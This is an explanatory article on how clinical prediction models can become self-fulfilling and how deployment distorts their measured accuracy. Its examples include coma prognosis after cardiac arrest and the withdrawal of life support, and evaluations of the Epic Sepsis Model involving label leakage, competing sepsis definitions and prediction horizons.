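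The 10% rule also assumes that patients with the lowest chance of survival have the least to gain. Balcarcel and colleagues point out that this may be true of someone with end-stage heart failure who cannot have a heart transplant, but someone who has had a stem-cell transplant may benefit from ECMO despite a high risk of death. To tell these patients apart, doctors need to know how each would do with and without ECMO.

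Existing ECMO models rarely provide that information. Van Geloven and colleagues cite a review of 58 studies of models that forecast how ECMO patients will fare. All 58 used only patients who had received ECMO, although the stated main aim of 11 was to help doctors decide who should start it. Because the data include no one who went without ECMO, they cannot show how much difference it makes.

In the case where a good model looks bad, the model forecasts which sepsis patients on a general ward will develop dangerously low blood pressure within six hours. Doctors respond to a warning by giving fluids and hydrocortisone. If this works, the patient's blood pressure never drops and the warning counts as a false alarm.

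Suppose the model flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would develop low blood pressure without extra treatment. If doctors act on half the warnings and the treatment works half the time, it prevents 10 of the 40 cases, and the measured positive predictive value falls from 40% to 30%. If doctors act on every warning and the treatment always works, the measured value falls to zero, even though that is the best possible result for the patients.

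Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, simulated this effect using a published hospital model. They took patients whom the model had flagged but doctors had not treated, and gave some of them a simulated treatment that prevented some of the bad outcomes. The AUROC fell further the more often the simulated doctors acted and the more often the treatment worked, although the model never changed. In further simulations, when the share of patients receiving treatment rose by 16 percentage points, the measured positive predictive value was about 65% below its true value and the measured sensitivity was about 40% below.

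One measure, the negative predictive value, was unaffected. It is the share of unflagged patients who do not have the outcome. If doctors respond only to alerts, they treat unflagged patients as they did before, so a fall in this share would still be a sign that the model had started to miss more cases.

A fall in accuracy can also mean that the model has become worse. Balcarcel and colleagues suggest recording how often doctors follow its recommendations, since a fall is more likely to be a sign of success if they usually do. But doctors can also follow bad recommendations, so this record alone can't show why accuracy fell, and a randomised trial may be necessary. Observed evidence for the harmful kind of loop comes mainly from patients in a coma.

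### If the mix of patients changes

The table of harm and benefit assumes that the two groups stay the same size. Suppose only 20 of the cancer centre's 200 patients have fast-growing tumours after it changes its policy. Their survival still falls from 40% to 20%, but the AUROC now falls too, from 0.60 to 0.57. According to the table, a fall in this situation means the policy helped patients.

Calibration is less sensitive to this problem. However many patients have fast tumours, the model forecasts 40% survival for them and only 20% survive.

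Van Amsterdam (2024) argues in *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* that a change in the mix of patients typically alters a forecasting model's AUROC but leaves a well-calibrated model calibrated. A forecast usually predicts an effect from its causes, such as a future heart attack from age and cholesterol. A clinic with older patients has more heart attacks, but the risk for a person of a given age and cholesterol level should be about the same as elsewhere.

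Diagnosis usually works in the other direction, from effects such as chest pain to the disease that causes them. If the disease becomes more common, the model's probabilities will be too low. But the disease still produces the same symptoms, so the AUROC stays the same.

Van Amsterdam tested part of this theory on 1,170 validation studies of cardiovascular models. The change in AUROC between a model's original study and later ones had about eight times as much variance for forecasting models as for diagnostic models. The evidence is thin because only 16 of the studies covered diagnostic models and the data included no measures of calibration. Many diagnostic models also use causes of disease, such as age. Still, the theory gives hospitals a reason to investigate a forecasting model whose calibration has changed, even if its AUROC has not.

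### With more groups and mixed earlier treatment

Most models use many features and produce a wide range of forecasts. Three groups are enough to break the rule about the AUROC. Suppose a hospital used to treat all of the following 100 patients, but now treats only those with a forecast above 70%:

| Forecast of survival | Patients | Survivors before | Survivors after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 45 | 9 | 9 |
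| 60% | 45 | 27 | 9 |
| 80% | 10 | 8 | 8 |

The treatment was helping only the patients with a 60% forecast, and 18 of them die because they lose it. The AUROC falls from 0.74 to 0.64 because the model still ranks these patients above those with a 20% forecast, although both groups now have the same chance of survival. In the two-group setting, a fall in AUROC would have meant that patients benefited.

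The calibration theorem is also less informative when patients with the same forecast respond differently to treatment. Suppose 100 patients have a forecast 40% chance of survival and the hospital withdraws their treatment. If the treatment had been helping half of them and harming the other half equally, 40% would still survive and the model would look calibrated, even though the new policy would have hurt 50 people. Researchers could detect this by checking calibration separately for different kinds of patients, but only if they knew which patients to separate.

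Van Amsterdam and colleagues also assume that doctors used to treat everyone or no one, but in practice doctors usually treated only some patients. Suppose they treated half of the patients with a good outlook and half of those with a poor one, and that treatment adds 20 percentage points to anyone's chance of survival. Survival is 60% in the group with a good outlook and 40% in the group with a poor one. If the hospital then treats everyone with a good outlook and no one with a poor one, survival rises to 70% in the first group and falls to 30% in the second.

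If the groups are equal in size, the AUROC rises from 0.60 to 0.70 and total deaths stay the same. Total deaths would rise if the treatment did more for patients with a poor outlook and fall if it did less for them, but the AUROC could still rise in either case.

Real treatment decisions are harder to analyse because doctors don't choose patients at random. They may treat those who seem most likely to benefit, judging by signs that never enter the records. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2024) considers a more general setting with many features and unrecorded influences of this kind. It defines the effect of deployment as the average outcome with the system in use minus the average outcome without it, and shows that researchers cannot estimate this effect from records of only one of the two situations unless they run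 an experiment or make further assumptions. A hospital with only records made since deployment therefore cannot tell whether the model has helped, however many patients those records cover.

The exact rules about AUROC therefore don't apply to most hospitals, but the more general warning still does, because each of these examples makes it harder to infer benefit or harm from accuracy.

### When doctors override the forecast

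The results also assume that doctors always follow the threshold. If they ignore it at random, the effects are smaller but of the same kind. Suppose the cancer centre's doctors still give radiotherapy to half the patients with fast tumours. Survival in that group falls to 30% instead of 20%, so 10 extra patients die instead of 20, and the AUROC rises to 0.65 instead of 0.71. If the doctors could identify the patients who needed radiotherapy and override the threshold for them, they could prevent the harm entirely.

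The same forecast can justify opposite decisions depending on the data behind it, so people need to know where a forecast came from to judge it well. Nyberg, Tugnoli and colleagues (2026), in *2-Step Agent*, give the example of a doctor whose patient has only two months to live, according to a model. If the model learned from patients who had received very little treatment, heavy treatment might help this patient live longer. If it learned from patients who had received the heaviest treatment available, more treatment would probably only add to the patient's suffering.

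Nyberg and colleagues simulated a doctor who sees a model's forecast and chooses between two doses of chemotherapy. She treats the forecast as evidence about how well the treatment works, not as an instruction, and updates her beliefs exactly as probability theory requires. Seeing the forecast corrected her belief and improved her patients' outcomes when she was wrong only about the treatment's effect. But if she was wrong about how earlier doctors had treated the patients in the training data, she could draw the wrong conclusion from the forecast, and her patients could do worse than with no model at all. The results were similar with up to 32 patient characteristics.

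Better calibration would not solve this problem, because even a calibrated forecast describes outcomes only under past treatment. The simulations used simple linear relationships, a single forecast, and doctors who reasoned more perfectly than real ones do. Even so, the simulations show that letting doctors override a model does not make it safe if the doctors do not know how the patients in its training data were treated.

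### What changes when the model makes a diagnosis

Accuracy measured after deployment is easier to interpret for diagnoses than for forecasts. In *Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness*, Zhang, Skalnes and colleagues (2026) developed a method that uses data from a randomised trial of an older version of a model to estimate how a new version would affect patients. The method links accuracy to outcomes by assuming that, other things being equal, a correct prediction never leads to a worse outcome than an incorrect one. It also assumes that the prediction does not change the correct answer. They note that this second assumption suits diagnosis, where doctors may be able to establish the correct answer for every patient afterwards.

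The radiotherapy example does not meet the requirement, because whether a patient survives six months depends on the treatment.

An accurate diagnostic model can still harm patients. Zhang and colleagues assume that doctors rely more on a model that performs well, so each of its mistakes may do more damage. But if the hospital determines every patient's true diagnosis the same way, deaths from those mistakes cannot raise the model's AUROC.

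## Coma prognosis and the withdrawal of life support

Intensive care has the clearest real example of a self-fulfilling forecast. When doctors restart a heart after a cardiac arrest, the patient often stays in a coma because the brain has gone without oxygen. Over the next few days, doctors use tests to forecast whether the patient will recover. If the forecast is poor, they and the family may decide to withdraw life support, and the patient dies. *Burying our mistakes*, an ethics paper on uncertain prognosis, reports that as many as 70% of deaths after acute brain injury result from withholding or withdrawing treatment.

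### How a death confirms the forecast

In *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?*, Mertens, King and colleagues (2021) describe a fictional patient called Hans. His tests suggest severe brain damage, his doctors and family end treatment, and he dies. Mertens and colleagues think that ending treatment may well have been reasonable. But a researcher who later checks the forecast finds a poor prognosis followed by a death and counts it as correct, even though nothing in the records shows whether Hans would have woken up if treatment had continued.

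In coma prognosis, a "positive" test result forecasts a poor outcome. The false-positive rate is the share flagged as hopeless among patients who would recover with continued treatment. In a hypothetical group of 200 comatose patients, 60 would recover with continued treatment. A test flags 6 of those 60 and 84 of the other 140. The table compares the results researchers would record if doctors kept treating everyone and if they withdrew treatment from every flagged patient.

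| Test result | Recovered, everyone treated | Poor outcome, everyone treated | Recovered, flagged patients untreated | Poor outcome, flagged patients untreated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 6 | 84 | 0 | 90 |
| Not flagged | 54 | 56 | 54 | 56 |

If everyone gets treatment, the false-positive rate is 6 out of 60, or 10%. If doctors withdraw treatment from flagged patients, it is 0 out of 54. The test then looks perfect because six people who could have recovered have died, much as extra deaths made the model look better in van Amsterdam and colleagues' radiotherapy example. If doctors withdrew treatment from a random two thirds of the flagged patients, two of the six would recover and the measured rate would be 2 out of 56, or 3.6%.

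Patients rarely survive the withdrawal of life support, so doctors rarely find out whether a forecast of poor recovery was wrong. *Implementation of locally processed neuron-specific enolase is associated with improved guideline-concordant neuroprognostication* covers 69 patients whose doctors withdrew treatment because of a poor neurological forecast, and 68 of them died in hospital.

Doctors see the patients who survive with severe brain damage after an overly hopeful forecast, but they never see the recoveries that withdrawing life support prevented. Mertens and colleagues warn that this may gradually make doctors more pessimistic.

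An autopsy checks a diagnosis more directly than it checks a forecast. A pathologist can see how badly the brain was damaged, but has to infer whether the patient would have woken up.

Most research on these tests does little to address self-fulfilling prophecies. *Do Neuroprognostic Studies in Comatose Cardiac Arrest Survivors Report Factors* (2025), a University of Florida review, examined 221 studies of tests that guidelines recommend. Of these, 109 mentioned the problem and 43 described a way of reducing it. Only 25 reported hiding results from the treating doctors, and only one reported keeping the test under study out of decisions about withdrawing life support.

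### Patients who might have recovered

Doctors often withdraw treatment early after a brain haemorrhage. *Intracerebral Hemorrhage with Intraventricular Extension* reports that nearly 30% of patients who die in hospital from the haemorrhage have aggressive care withdrawn within 24 hours of admission. *Clinicians’ Perceptions of the Appropriateness of Neurocritical Care for Patients* attributes such early decisions to pessimism among doctors and nurses, and notes that some of these patients might have had an acceptable outcome with active treatment.

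*Factors influencing withdrawal of life-sustaining treatments in patients* (Abboud, Jutras and colleagues, 2026), a review of 81 studies of severe brain injury, found that doctors were consistently more likely to withdraw treatment from older patients, whatever the severity of their injury. It cites a study of brain haemorrhage in which Becker and colleagues found that the odds of withdrawal rose about 1.6-fold with each decade of age, and that older patients were also less likely to have surgery. A forecasting model trained on such records would learn that age predicts death, but it could not separate the effect of age itself from the effect of doctors giving up sooner on older people. Most of the American studies that examined race found that doctors withdrew treatment from white patients more often, so a model could also learn that the same injury is deadlier in a white patient.

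Researchers can estimate what would have happened with continued treatment by looking at similar patients who received it. Mass General Brigham's *Study Reveals Patients with Brain Injuries Who Died After Withdrawal* (2024) describes how researchers used data on 1,392 intensive care patients at 18 trauma centres from TRACK-TBI, an American study of traumatic brain injury. They calculated each patient's probability of having treatment withdrawn from personal details, social circumstances and the injury. They then paired patients who died after withdrawal with patients who had a similar probability but whose treatment continued.

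*Recovery Potential in Patients Who Died After Withdrawal of Life-Sustaining Treatment* (Sanders et al., 2024) reports that 80 of the 90 patients who died after withdrawal had a match. Researchers followed 56 of the matches for six months, and 31 of them died. More than 30% of the 25 survivors (at least eight people) regained at least partial independence. Among the patients with the highest probability of withdrawal (27% to 70%), nobody had regained that much independence by six months, but some had by twelve.

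Matching can only account for what the researchers recorded. If doctors withdrew treatment from patients who looked worse in ways the data missed, the matched patients who stayed on treatment were already healthier, and the estimate is too optimistic. Even so, the results are hard to reconcile with the assumption that everyone who died after withdrawal would have done badly anyway.

Stopping follow-up too early can also make a pessimistic forecast look right. UPMC's *Timing of Recovery After Severe Traumatic Brain Injury* (2026) describes a study that followed patients at one American centre for two years. Of those who were fully dependent three months after the injury, more than a third were at least partly independent by the end. If follow-up had stopped at three months, a forecast of a poor outcome would have seemed correct for all of them.

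In *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest Who Die After Limitations*, Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025) asked experts to judge whether patients who died with uncertain prospects could have recovered. Of 2,391 comatose patients at one American centre, 620 woke up and left hospital alive, and 340 either left hospital still unresponsive or were brain dead. The other 1,431 died in ways that left their prospects uncertain. Doctors had withdrawn treatment from 867 of them, and 564 had died of organ failure or another cardiac arrest, possibly after doctors held back some treatments. The best possible recovery rate was therefore between 26%, if none of the 1,431 could have recovered, and 86%, if all of them could have.

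Elmer and colleagues had 38 specialists review the uncertain cases, with three or four assigned to each. In 913 cases (64%), at least one expert thought the patient had had at least a 1% chance of waking up and leaving hospital. That figure depends on the most optimistic expert on each case, and the median estimate was below 1%. All the experts on a case put the chance at 1% or more in only 227 cases, and at least one put it at 10% or more in 203.

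The researchers also included 30 patients who had recovered, without telling the experts. The experts did well on these, never putting the chance of recovery at 25% or lower. But nobody can check their estimates for the patients who died, and Elmer and colleagues acknowledge that the experts had learned to make forecasts without this feedback.

### Countries where doctors rarely withdraw treatment

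Hospitals that keep treating patients regardless of their test results provide a better check on the forecasts. *External validation of the 2020 ERC/ESICM prognostication strategy algorithm after cardiac arrest* (Youn, Park and colleagues, 2022) used a South Korean registry in which doctors had withdrawn treatment from only 12 of 1,373 patients. It tested a European rule under which a poor outcome is likely if a patient who is still unconscious after 72 hours has at least two of six warning signs. The signs include missing eye reflexes, severely abnormal brain activity and extensive damage on a brain scan.

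Of 660 patients who were still unconscious on the fourth day, 108 had a good outcome six months after the arrest, meaning they could at least manage daily life independently. The rule flagged none of these 108 patients, and it flagged 58% of those with a poor outcome. Single signs were less reliable. For example, brain scans showed extensive damage in 9 of the 99 scanned patients who had a good outcome.

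Although no false positives were found, the true rate could be above zero. The 95% confidence interval for the rule as a whole extends to 3.4%. For one pair of signs it extends to 31%, because only ten patients with good outcomes had undergone both tests.

Doctors who don't withdraw treatment may still withhold it. *Eleven-year retrospective study characterizing patients with severe brain damage* found that doctors at two Japanese hospitals withheld further treatment from most patients with a poor neurological prognosis. If Korean doctors did the same, forecasts of a poor outcome could also have contributed to some of the deaths in the registry. But after six months, 101 of the 660 patients were severely disabled or in a coma or vegetative state, so Korean hospitals did keep many badly injured patients alive.

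### The German study

*Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy* (Goetze, Rémi and colleagues, 2026) tried to remove the bias in a country where withdrawal is common. Between 2014 and 2017, the researchers enrolled patients at eight German hospitals who were still in a coma three days after a cardiac arrest. Of the 149 who qualified, they excluded 39 whose doctors withdrew life support within four weeks and lost track of nine. After a year, 68 of the remaining 101 (67.3%) had a poor outcome, meaning moderately severe disability or worse, and 43 of them had died.

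The study used four unfavourable markers:

- The pupils don't react to light and the eyes don't blink when touched.
- An electroencephalogram (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity, shows almost none or only short bursts.
- An electrical pulse at the wrist produces no response in the cortex on either side of the brain.
- The blood contains at least 90 micrograms per litre of neuron-specific enolase (NSE), a protein that damaged nerve cells release.

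The table shows how many patients with good outcomes had each marker, using the latest result available within one week and within two weeks of the arrest.

| Marker | Good outcomes flagged, within 7 days | Good outcomes flagged, within 14 days |
|---|---|---|
| No eye reflexes | 5 of 29 | 1 of 33 |
| Severely abnormal EEG | 2 of 19 | 0 of 20 |
| No cortical response | 0 of 16 | 0 of 20 |
| High NSE | 0 of 32 | 0 of 33 |
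| Two or more markers | 1 of 30 | 0 of 33 |

A single marker in the first week was weak evidence of a poor outcome, since 5 of the 18 patients with exactly one later did well. By the second week, 16 patients had two or more markers, and all of them did badly.

Sixteen patients are too few to show that two or more markers always mean a bad outcome. If each patient like these had a 20% chance of a good outcome, all 16 would still do badly about 3% of the time. The exact 95% confidence interval for the chance of a good outcome despite two or more markers runs from zero to about 21%. The upper limit for the false-positive rate is lower, about 11%, because that rate is based on the 33 patients who did well. A family deciding whether to withdraw life support needs the 21% limit, because they know that the patient has the markers but not what the outcome would be.

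The excluded patients are a bigger worry, because theirs are the forecasts that may have been self-fulfilling. Goetze and colleagues compared the excluded patients' test results with those of the patients in the study. The cortical response was missing in 48% of the excluded patients who had the test, compared with 7% of those who did badly under continued treatment and none of those who did well. The median NSE level was 82 in the excluded patients, 30 in those who did badly and 20 in those who did well. A model fitted to the study patients gave 27 of the 30 excluded patients with complete data at least a 90% chance of a poor outcome.

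This makes it unlikely that doctors withdrew treatment from many patients who would have recovered, but the argument is partly circular. The model's forecasts for the excluded patients are right only if the markers mean the same for them as for the patients whose treatment continued, and nobody can check that. Excluding these patients also left little evidence about the most severe results. Only three patients lacked a cortical response in the second-week results, so the study barely tested that marker.

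Treating doctors and families also knew the test results. Excluding withdrawals in the first four weeks removed the most direct effect of that knowledge, but doctors could still have limited treatment later. Goetze and colleagues did not systematically record causes of death or later decisions to limit treatment, so some of the 43 deaths may have resulted from self-fulfilling predictions.

The combined markers have nevertheless passed the best test available. Goetze and colleagues point out that an Italian study, in which doctors did not withdraw treatment, also found no false positives for any recommended pair of markers. The three studies avoided the bias in different ways, so the bias is unlikely to explain all their results. *Prognostic value of ‘late’ electroencephalography recordings in patients with cardiopulmonary resuscitation* also reports no unexpected late recoveries among patients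 whose treatment continued despite poor findings.

The evidence for single markers is weaker. Mertens and colleagues cite an estimated false-positive rate of 7.7% for a missing cortical response. In the two studies, 38 patients with good outcomes had this test, either in Korea or by the second week in Germany, and none lacked the response. If the true rate were 7.7%, the chance of seeing no false positives among 38 patients would be about 5%, so the two studies cast doubt on the estimate without ruling it out.

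The combined markers also don't settle most cases. In the German study, they identified only 16 of the 66 patients who had enough test results and did badly. Of the 67 patients with no unfavourable markers by the second week, 32 did well and 35 did badly. Repeated checks for signs of awareness helped with these uncertain cases. A model based on age and three of the markers had an AUROC of 0.89, which rose to 0.93 when each patient's best score from the first two weeks was added. The first score alone did not distinguish patients who would do well from those who would do badly.

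### What machine learning inherits

Some researchers want to improve these forecasts by training models on continuous EEG recordings. Mertens and colleagues explain that hiding a new test's results from doctors isn't enough to evaluate it fairly, because doctors still use the old tests to decide whose treatment to withdraw, and those decisions affect the outcomes used to judge the new test. In the invented example, a perfect new test would predict recovery for the six patients whom the old test wrongly flagged. All six would die after doctors withdrew treatment, so researchers would count six mistakes against the new test. A test that wrongly flagged the same six patients would appear to have been right about them.

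Hiding the results from the treating doctor is also difficult, because that doctor may be one of the researchers and an EEG can reveal seizures that need treatment. Once a hospital adopts a model, retraining it on the deaths that follow its forecasts can create the same loop as in Balcarcel and colleagues' ECMO example.

Mertens and colleagues recommend that researchers allow for the old tests' estimated false-positive rate and exclude any patient whose doctors asked to see the new results. Ideally, researchers would also avoid training models on outcomes that current tests have influenced. Because this could leave too little data, Mertens and colleagues suggest working with countries where withdrawal of life support is rare, while allowing for differences in resuscitation and intensive care.

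De-Arteaga and Elmer add in *Self-fulfilling prophecies and machine learning in resuscitation science* (2023) that a model's mistakes can create new self-fulfilling prophecies, and that doctors and models can reinforce each other's errors. Even decisions that were once correct can become self-fulfilling if treatment later improves, as it might with ECMO.

Prince, Wilkinson and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and medical futility*, share the worry about feedback. They still think that, under certain conditions, AI could help resolve disputes over whether further treatment is futile, because doctors' judgments of futility are already subjective and inconsistent. But they point out that any numerical cut-off, such as a 1% chance of recovery, is arbitrary, and that a patient may reasonably want a treatment with a very small chance of success if the alternative is certain death.

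### How long to wait

Guidelines for cardiac arrest recommend waiting at least 72 hours before making a forecast and combining several kinds of test. *Neurological prognostication after cardiac arrest* (Amorim, Plotnik and Castilhos, 2026) explains that some reflexes can return during the first 48 hours and that sedatives can hide a patient's responses, so doctors should also wait for the drugs to clear. *Early Prediction of Neurological Outcome After Cardiac Arrest* describes a trial whose protocol forbids withdrawing life support before 72 hours on the basis of a poor neurological forecast alone.

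Guidelines for brain haemorrhage also advise against limiting treatment early, and Goetze and colleagues cite guidelines on prolonged unconsciousness that warn doctors not to assume in the first 28 days that every patient has a poor prognosis. For severe traumatic brain injury, Mass General Brigham noted in 2024 that no guideline or precise algorithm could identify which patients were likely to recover.

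Doctors often withdraw treatment sooner. Lagebrant's *Feasibility study of predicting functional outcome after cardiac arrest* analysed 1,829 patients from a large trial. Doctors withdrew treatment from the same share, 36%, of patients who did and did not have the trial's formal assessment. The median time to withdrawal was 141 hours for assessed patients and 53 hours for the others, although more of the early withdrawals were for reasons other than brain damage. At the centre that Elmer and colleagues studied, a quarter of the withdrawals for a poor neurological forecast happened within 37 hours.

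Even 72 hours is too short for some patients. In that study, a quarter of the patients who woke up and survived took more than 91 hours to wake. But waiting longer also risks a patient surviving with a degree of disability they would never have accepted.

In the German study, one patient had a severely abnormal EEG and no eye reflexes in the first week. Those two signs could have justified withdrawal under the European rule. By the second week the patient had no unfavourable markers, and a year later had a good outcome.

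## Sepsis alerts between diagnosis and forecast

Sepsis alerts predict sepsis only hours or days ahead, so hospitals soon learn whether a patient developed it. Yet researchers have published very different results for a single product, the Epic Sepsis Model, which suggests that delay is not the main obstacle to checking forecasts. Epic Systems, an American maker of electronic health records, released the first version in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. About every 15 minutes, the software uses a patient's record to calculate a score from 0 to 100. If the score reaches the hospital's chosen threshold, staff get an alert.

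### An alert that echoes the doctor

In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested version 1 on their hospital's patients. Wong's team found an AUROC of 0.63, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026). At a threshold of 6, the model's sensitivity was 33% and its positive predictive value was 12%. Epic disputed the findings, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*.

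Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, then examined whether the model identified sepsis before the doctors did. They used 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan, 3,766 of them with sepsis. They inferred that a doctor suspected sepsis from orders for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, blood cultures or a test for lactate, which can build up in the blood during sepsis. In 85% of the stays with sepsis, at least one of these orders came before the patient met the formal criteria. The table shows how the model's accuracy depended on which of its scores they counted.

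| Scores counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only scores before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only scores before the first sign of a doctor's suspicion | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The 0.87 includes scores from after the patient already had sepsis, so it partly measures detection. The 0.47 is no better than guessing.

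Version 1 used antibiotics as an input, which helps explain the fall. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients develop sepsis, and a model's only input is whether a doctor has ordered antibiotics. Doctors order them early for 40 of the 50 and for 95 of the other 950. The model flags everyone with an order, so its sensitivity is 80%, its specificity is 90% and its AUROC is 0.85. But before the doctors place their orders, every patient has the same score and the AUROC is 0.5. The model flags only patients whose doctors already suspect a problem, which Kamran and colleagues call label leakage. Other inputs can leak in the same way. In Michigan Engineering's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), Jenna Wiens, a computer scientist who worked on the study, suspects that some of the AI tool's data encode doctors' suspicions, "perhaps unintentionally".

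Leakage probably does not explain the whole fall. Kamran and colleagues also built a simple model from vital signs, nurses' assessments, demographics and past visits, without doctors' orders. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51, a drop of 0.09 compared with 0.15 for Epic's model. Much of the difficulty may therefore come from having to predict earlier with less data.

Diagnostic programs can have leaking inputs too. A program that diagnoses breast cancer would have this flaw if one of its inputs was whether a doctor had already ordered a biopsy.

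In Houston, version 1's alerts often came too late. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, studied 145,885 visits to two emergency departments where staff saw the alerts. Patients had both an alert and sepsis in 2,253 visits, and in half of these the alert came after the sepsis had begun. Only 7.6% of alerts came within the six hours before sepsis.

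### Competing definitions of sepsis

Sepsis has no definitive test comparable to a biopsy. The accepted standard is for doctors to review each patient's record, which is impractical for hundreds of thousands of hospital stays, so researchers use rules that a computer can apply. Epic's analysis of version 1 relied on billing codes. In IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the Michigan researchers says that Epic's analysis was not wrong but that billing codes alone are an imprecise guide to when sepsis begins. Dutta and colleagues cite a study by Cull and colleagues that used billing codes and found an AUROC of 0.83 for version 1, well above Michigan's 0.63. The two studies covered different patients, so the difference in how they defined sepsis may explain only part of the gap.

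Dutta and colleagues isolated the effect of the definition by applying three of them to the same scores. They tested version 2, which Epic released in 2022 and which hospitals can train on their own records. For almost six months in 2024, the software scored patients in 198,494 visits to the Mass General Brigham hospitals without showing the results to staff. The researchers used these definitions:

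- Sepsis-3, which is common in research, requires organ dysfunction and a suspected infection. The evidence of suspicion is that a doctor ordered cultures and antibiotics.
- SEP-1, which American hospitals use to report the quality of their care, requires organ dysfunction and at least two signs of inflammation.
- The Adult Sepsis Event, designed for public health surveillance, requires organ dysfunction and sustained antibiotic treatment.

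The last two columns of the table are for thresholds that balance sensitivity against specificity.

| Definition | Visits with sepsis | AUROC | Positive predictive value | Median warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | 5,832 | 0.89 | 11.4% | 3.4 hours |
| SEP-1 | 2,366 | 0.94 | 6.8% | 4.5 hours |
| Adult Sepsis Event | 3,881 | 0.85 | 5.9% | 1.4 hours |

The model ranked patients best under SEP-1, but its alerts were right most often under Sepsis-3, partly because more than twice as many visits met that definition. Mass General Brigham had also trained the model on Sepsis-3. A vendor and a critic could therefore each choose a respectable definition and reach different conclusions from the same scores.

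Definitions that depend on treatment also miss the patients who would benefit most from an alert. If a patient has sepsis but nobody notices it or orders antibiotics, she does not meet the Sepsis-3 definition, so a correct alert counts as a false alarm.

The dispute over what counts as sepsis is a problem for diagnosis, and so also for forecasting. It would affect even a program designed only to detect whether a patient has sepsis now.

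### Version 2 in use and in silence

In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested version 2 of the model in 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems where its alerts were live. They set the model's threshold at each health system so that it caught 60% of sepsis cases.

| Health system | AUROC before sepsis criteria | AUROC before doctors' first order | Positive predictive value |
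|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 0.80 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 0.82 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 0.89 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 0.90 | 20% |

Version 1, running silently on the same patients, had AUROCs of 0.65 to 0.84. Version 2 also lost little accuracy when the researchers counted only scores from before doctors first ordered antibiotics, cultures or a lactate test, so it seems to depend much less on doctors' suspicions, although Dutta and colleagues list medicines and procedures among its inputs.

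Epic advises against using the model's scores from the first hour if the patient's blood count is not yet available, so Wong and colleagues excluded patients who developed sepsis during that time. These patients made up between 10% of sepsis cases (at Emory) and 30% (at Michigan).

To catch 60% of cases, Michigan needed a threshold of 14 and Emory needed 37, so a threshold that worked at one would not have worked at the other. Version 1's performance had also varied between hospitals. Malcom reports in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* that it did worse at those with more sepsis and more cancer patients.

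Dutta and colleagues also conclude that version 2 did not perform significantly worse when they counted only scores from before doctors recognised sepsis. This is partly because they dated the onset of Sepsis-3 from the orders for cultures or antibiotics, so excluding scores after those orders removed little. Under SEP-1, which does not depend on orders, the AUROC did fall slightly.

Their result for lactate tests is harder to reconcile with the conclusion. When they counted only scores from before the first lactate order, the AUROC for Sepsis-3 fell from 0.89 to 0.75. This matters because lactate was the first order in 47% of the sepsis cases that Kamran and colleagues studied. But a measure that summarises positive predictive value across all thresholds rose from 0.24 to 0.38, so the restriction may also have changed the mix of patients. The evidence is also mixed because Wong and colleagues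 applied the same restriction and found a drop of no more than 0.02 at any of their four sites.

Wong and colleagues call their study prognostic and Dutta and colleagues call theirs diagnostic, although both teams tested version 2 of the model and published in the same journal less than six weeks apart. Both studies evaluated forecasts, because they checked the model's scores against whether the patient met the criteria later in the stay.

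Some of those forecasts were probably early detection. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* describes a survey in which 153 clinicians read accounts of eight real sepsis cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics seven hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition. People answering a survey about sepsis may suspect it sooner than they would on a busy ward. But if seven hours is roughly right, an alert three hours before the official onset can count as a successful forecast and still come after a good doctor would have acted.

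### How the horizon changes the score

Suppose the model flags a patient on Monday and she develops sepsis on Thursday. The alert was right if it predicted sepsis at any point in her hospital stay, but wrong if it predicted sepsis within twelve hours. In Wong and colleagues' study, sepsis followed 2% to 4% of the scores above the threshold within four hours, 3% to 5% within twelve hours, and 13% to 26% by the end of the stay. With a twelve-hour horizon, staff would have to evaluate 21 to 35 alerts to find one case.

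A model's measured accuracy also depends on which of a patient's many scores researchers count. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) ran version 2 silently during 31,951 stays at three Massachusetts hospitals, without training it on local records. The AUROC was 0.86 when they used one score per stay, but averaged 0.62 when they checked every hour whether a recent high score was followed by sepsis within eight hours. The positive predictive value fell from 14.5% to about 4%, or from one true alert for every six false ones to one for every 24.

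The method with one score per stay favours the model. For patients who developed sepsis, Tuttle and colleagues used the highest score in the eight hours beforehand, which excluded any earlier false alarms. For other patients, they used the highest score of the whole stay, but those stays were short, with a median of 4.7 hours compared with 6.8 days for stays with sepsis, which left less time for a false alarm. Nobody could choose scores this way in practice, because it requires knowing who will develop sepsis and when.

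Hospitals often mute an alert for hours after it first appears, to spare staff repeated warnings. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute, the AUROC fell to 0.53. They think early false alarms silenced later alerts that would have been correct.

These hospitals used Epic's general version of the model, and local training would probably have improved the results. Even so, the 0.86 and 0.62 figures come from the same model and the same group of patients.

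Only forecasts require a choice of horizon. Choosing among repeated scores could be a problem for any program that monitors patients continuously, but it is worse for forecasts because each score also has its own horizon. Forecasts and diagnoses both need to come before the doctor acts, since an alert that correctly diagnoses sepsis is useless if treatment has already begun.

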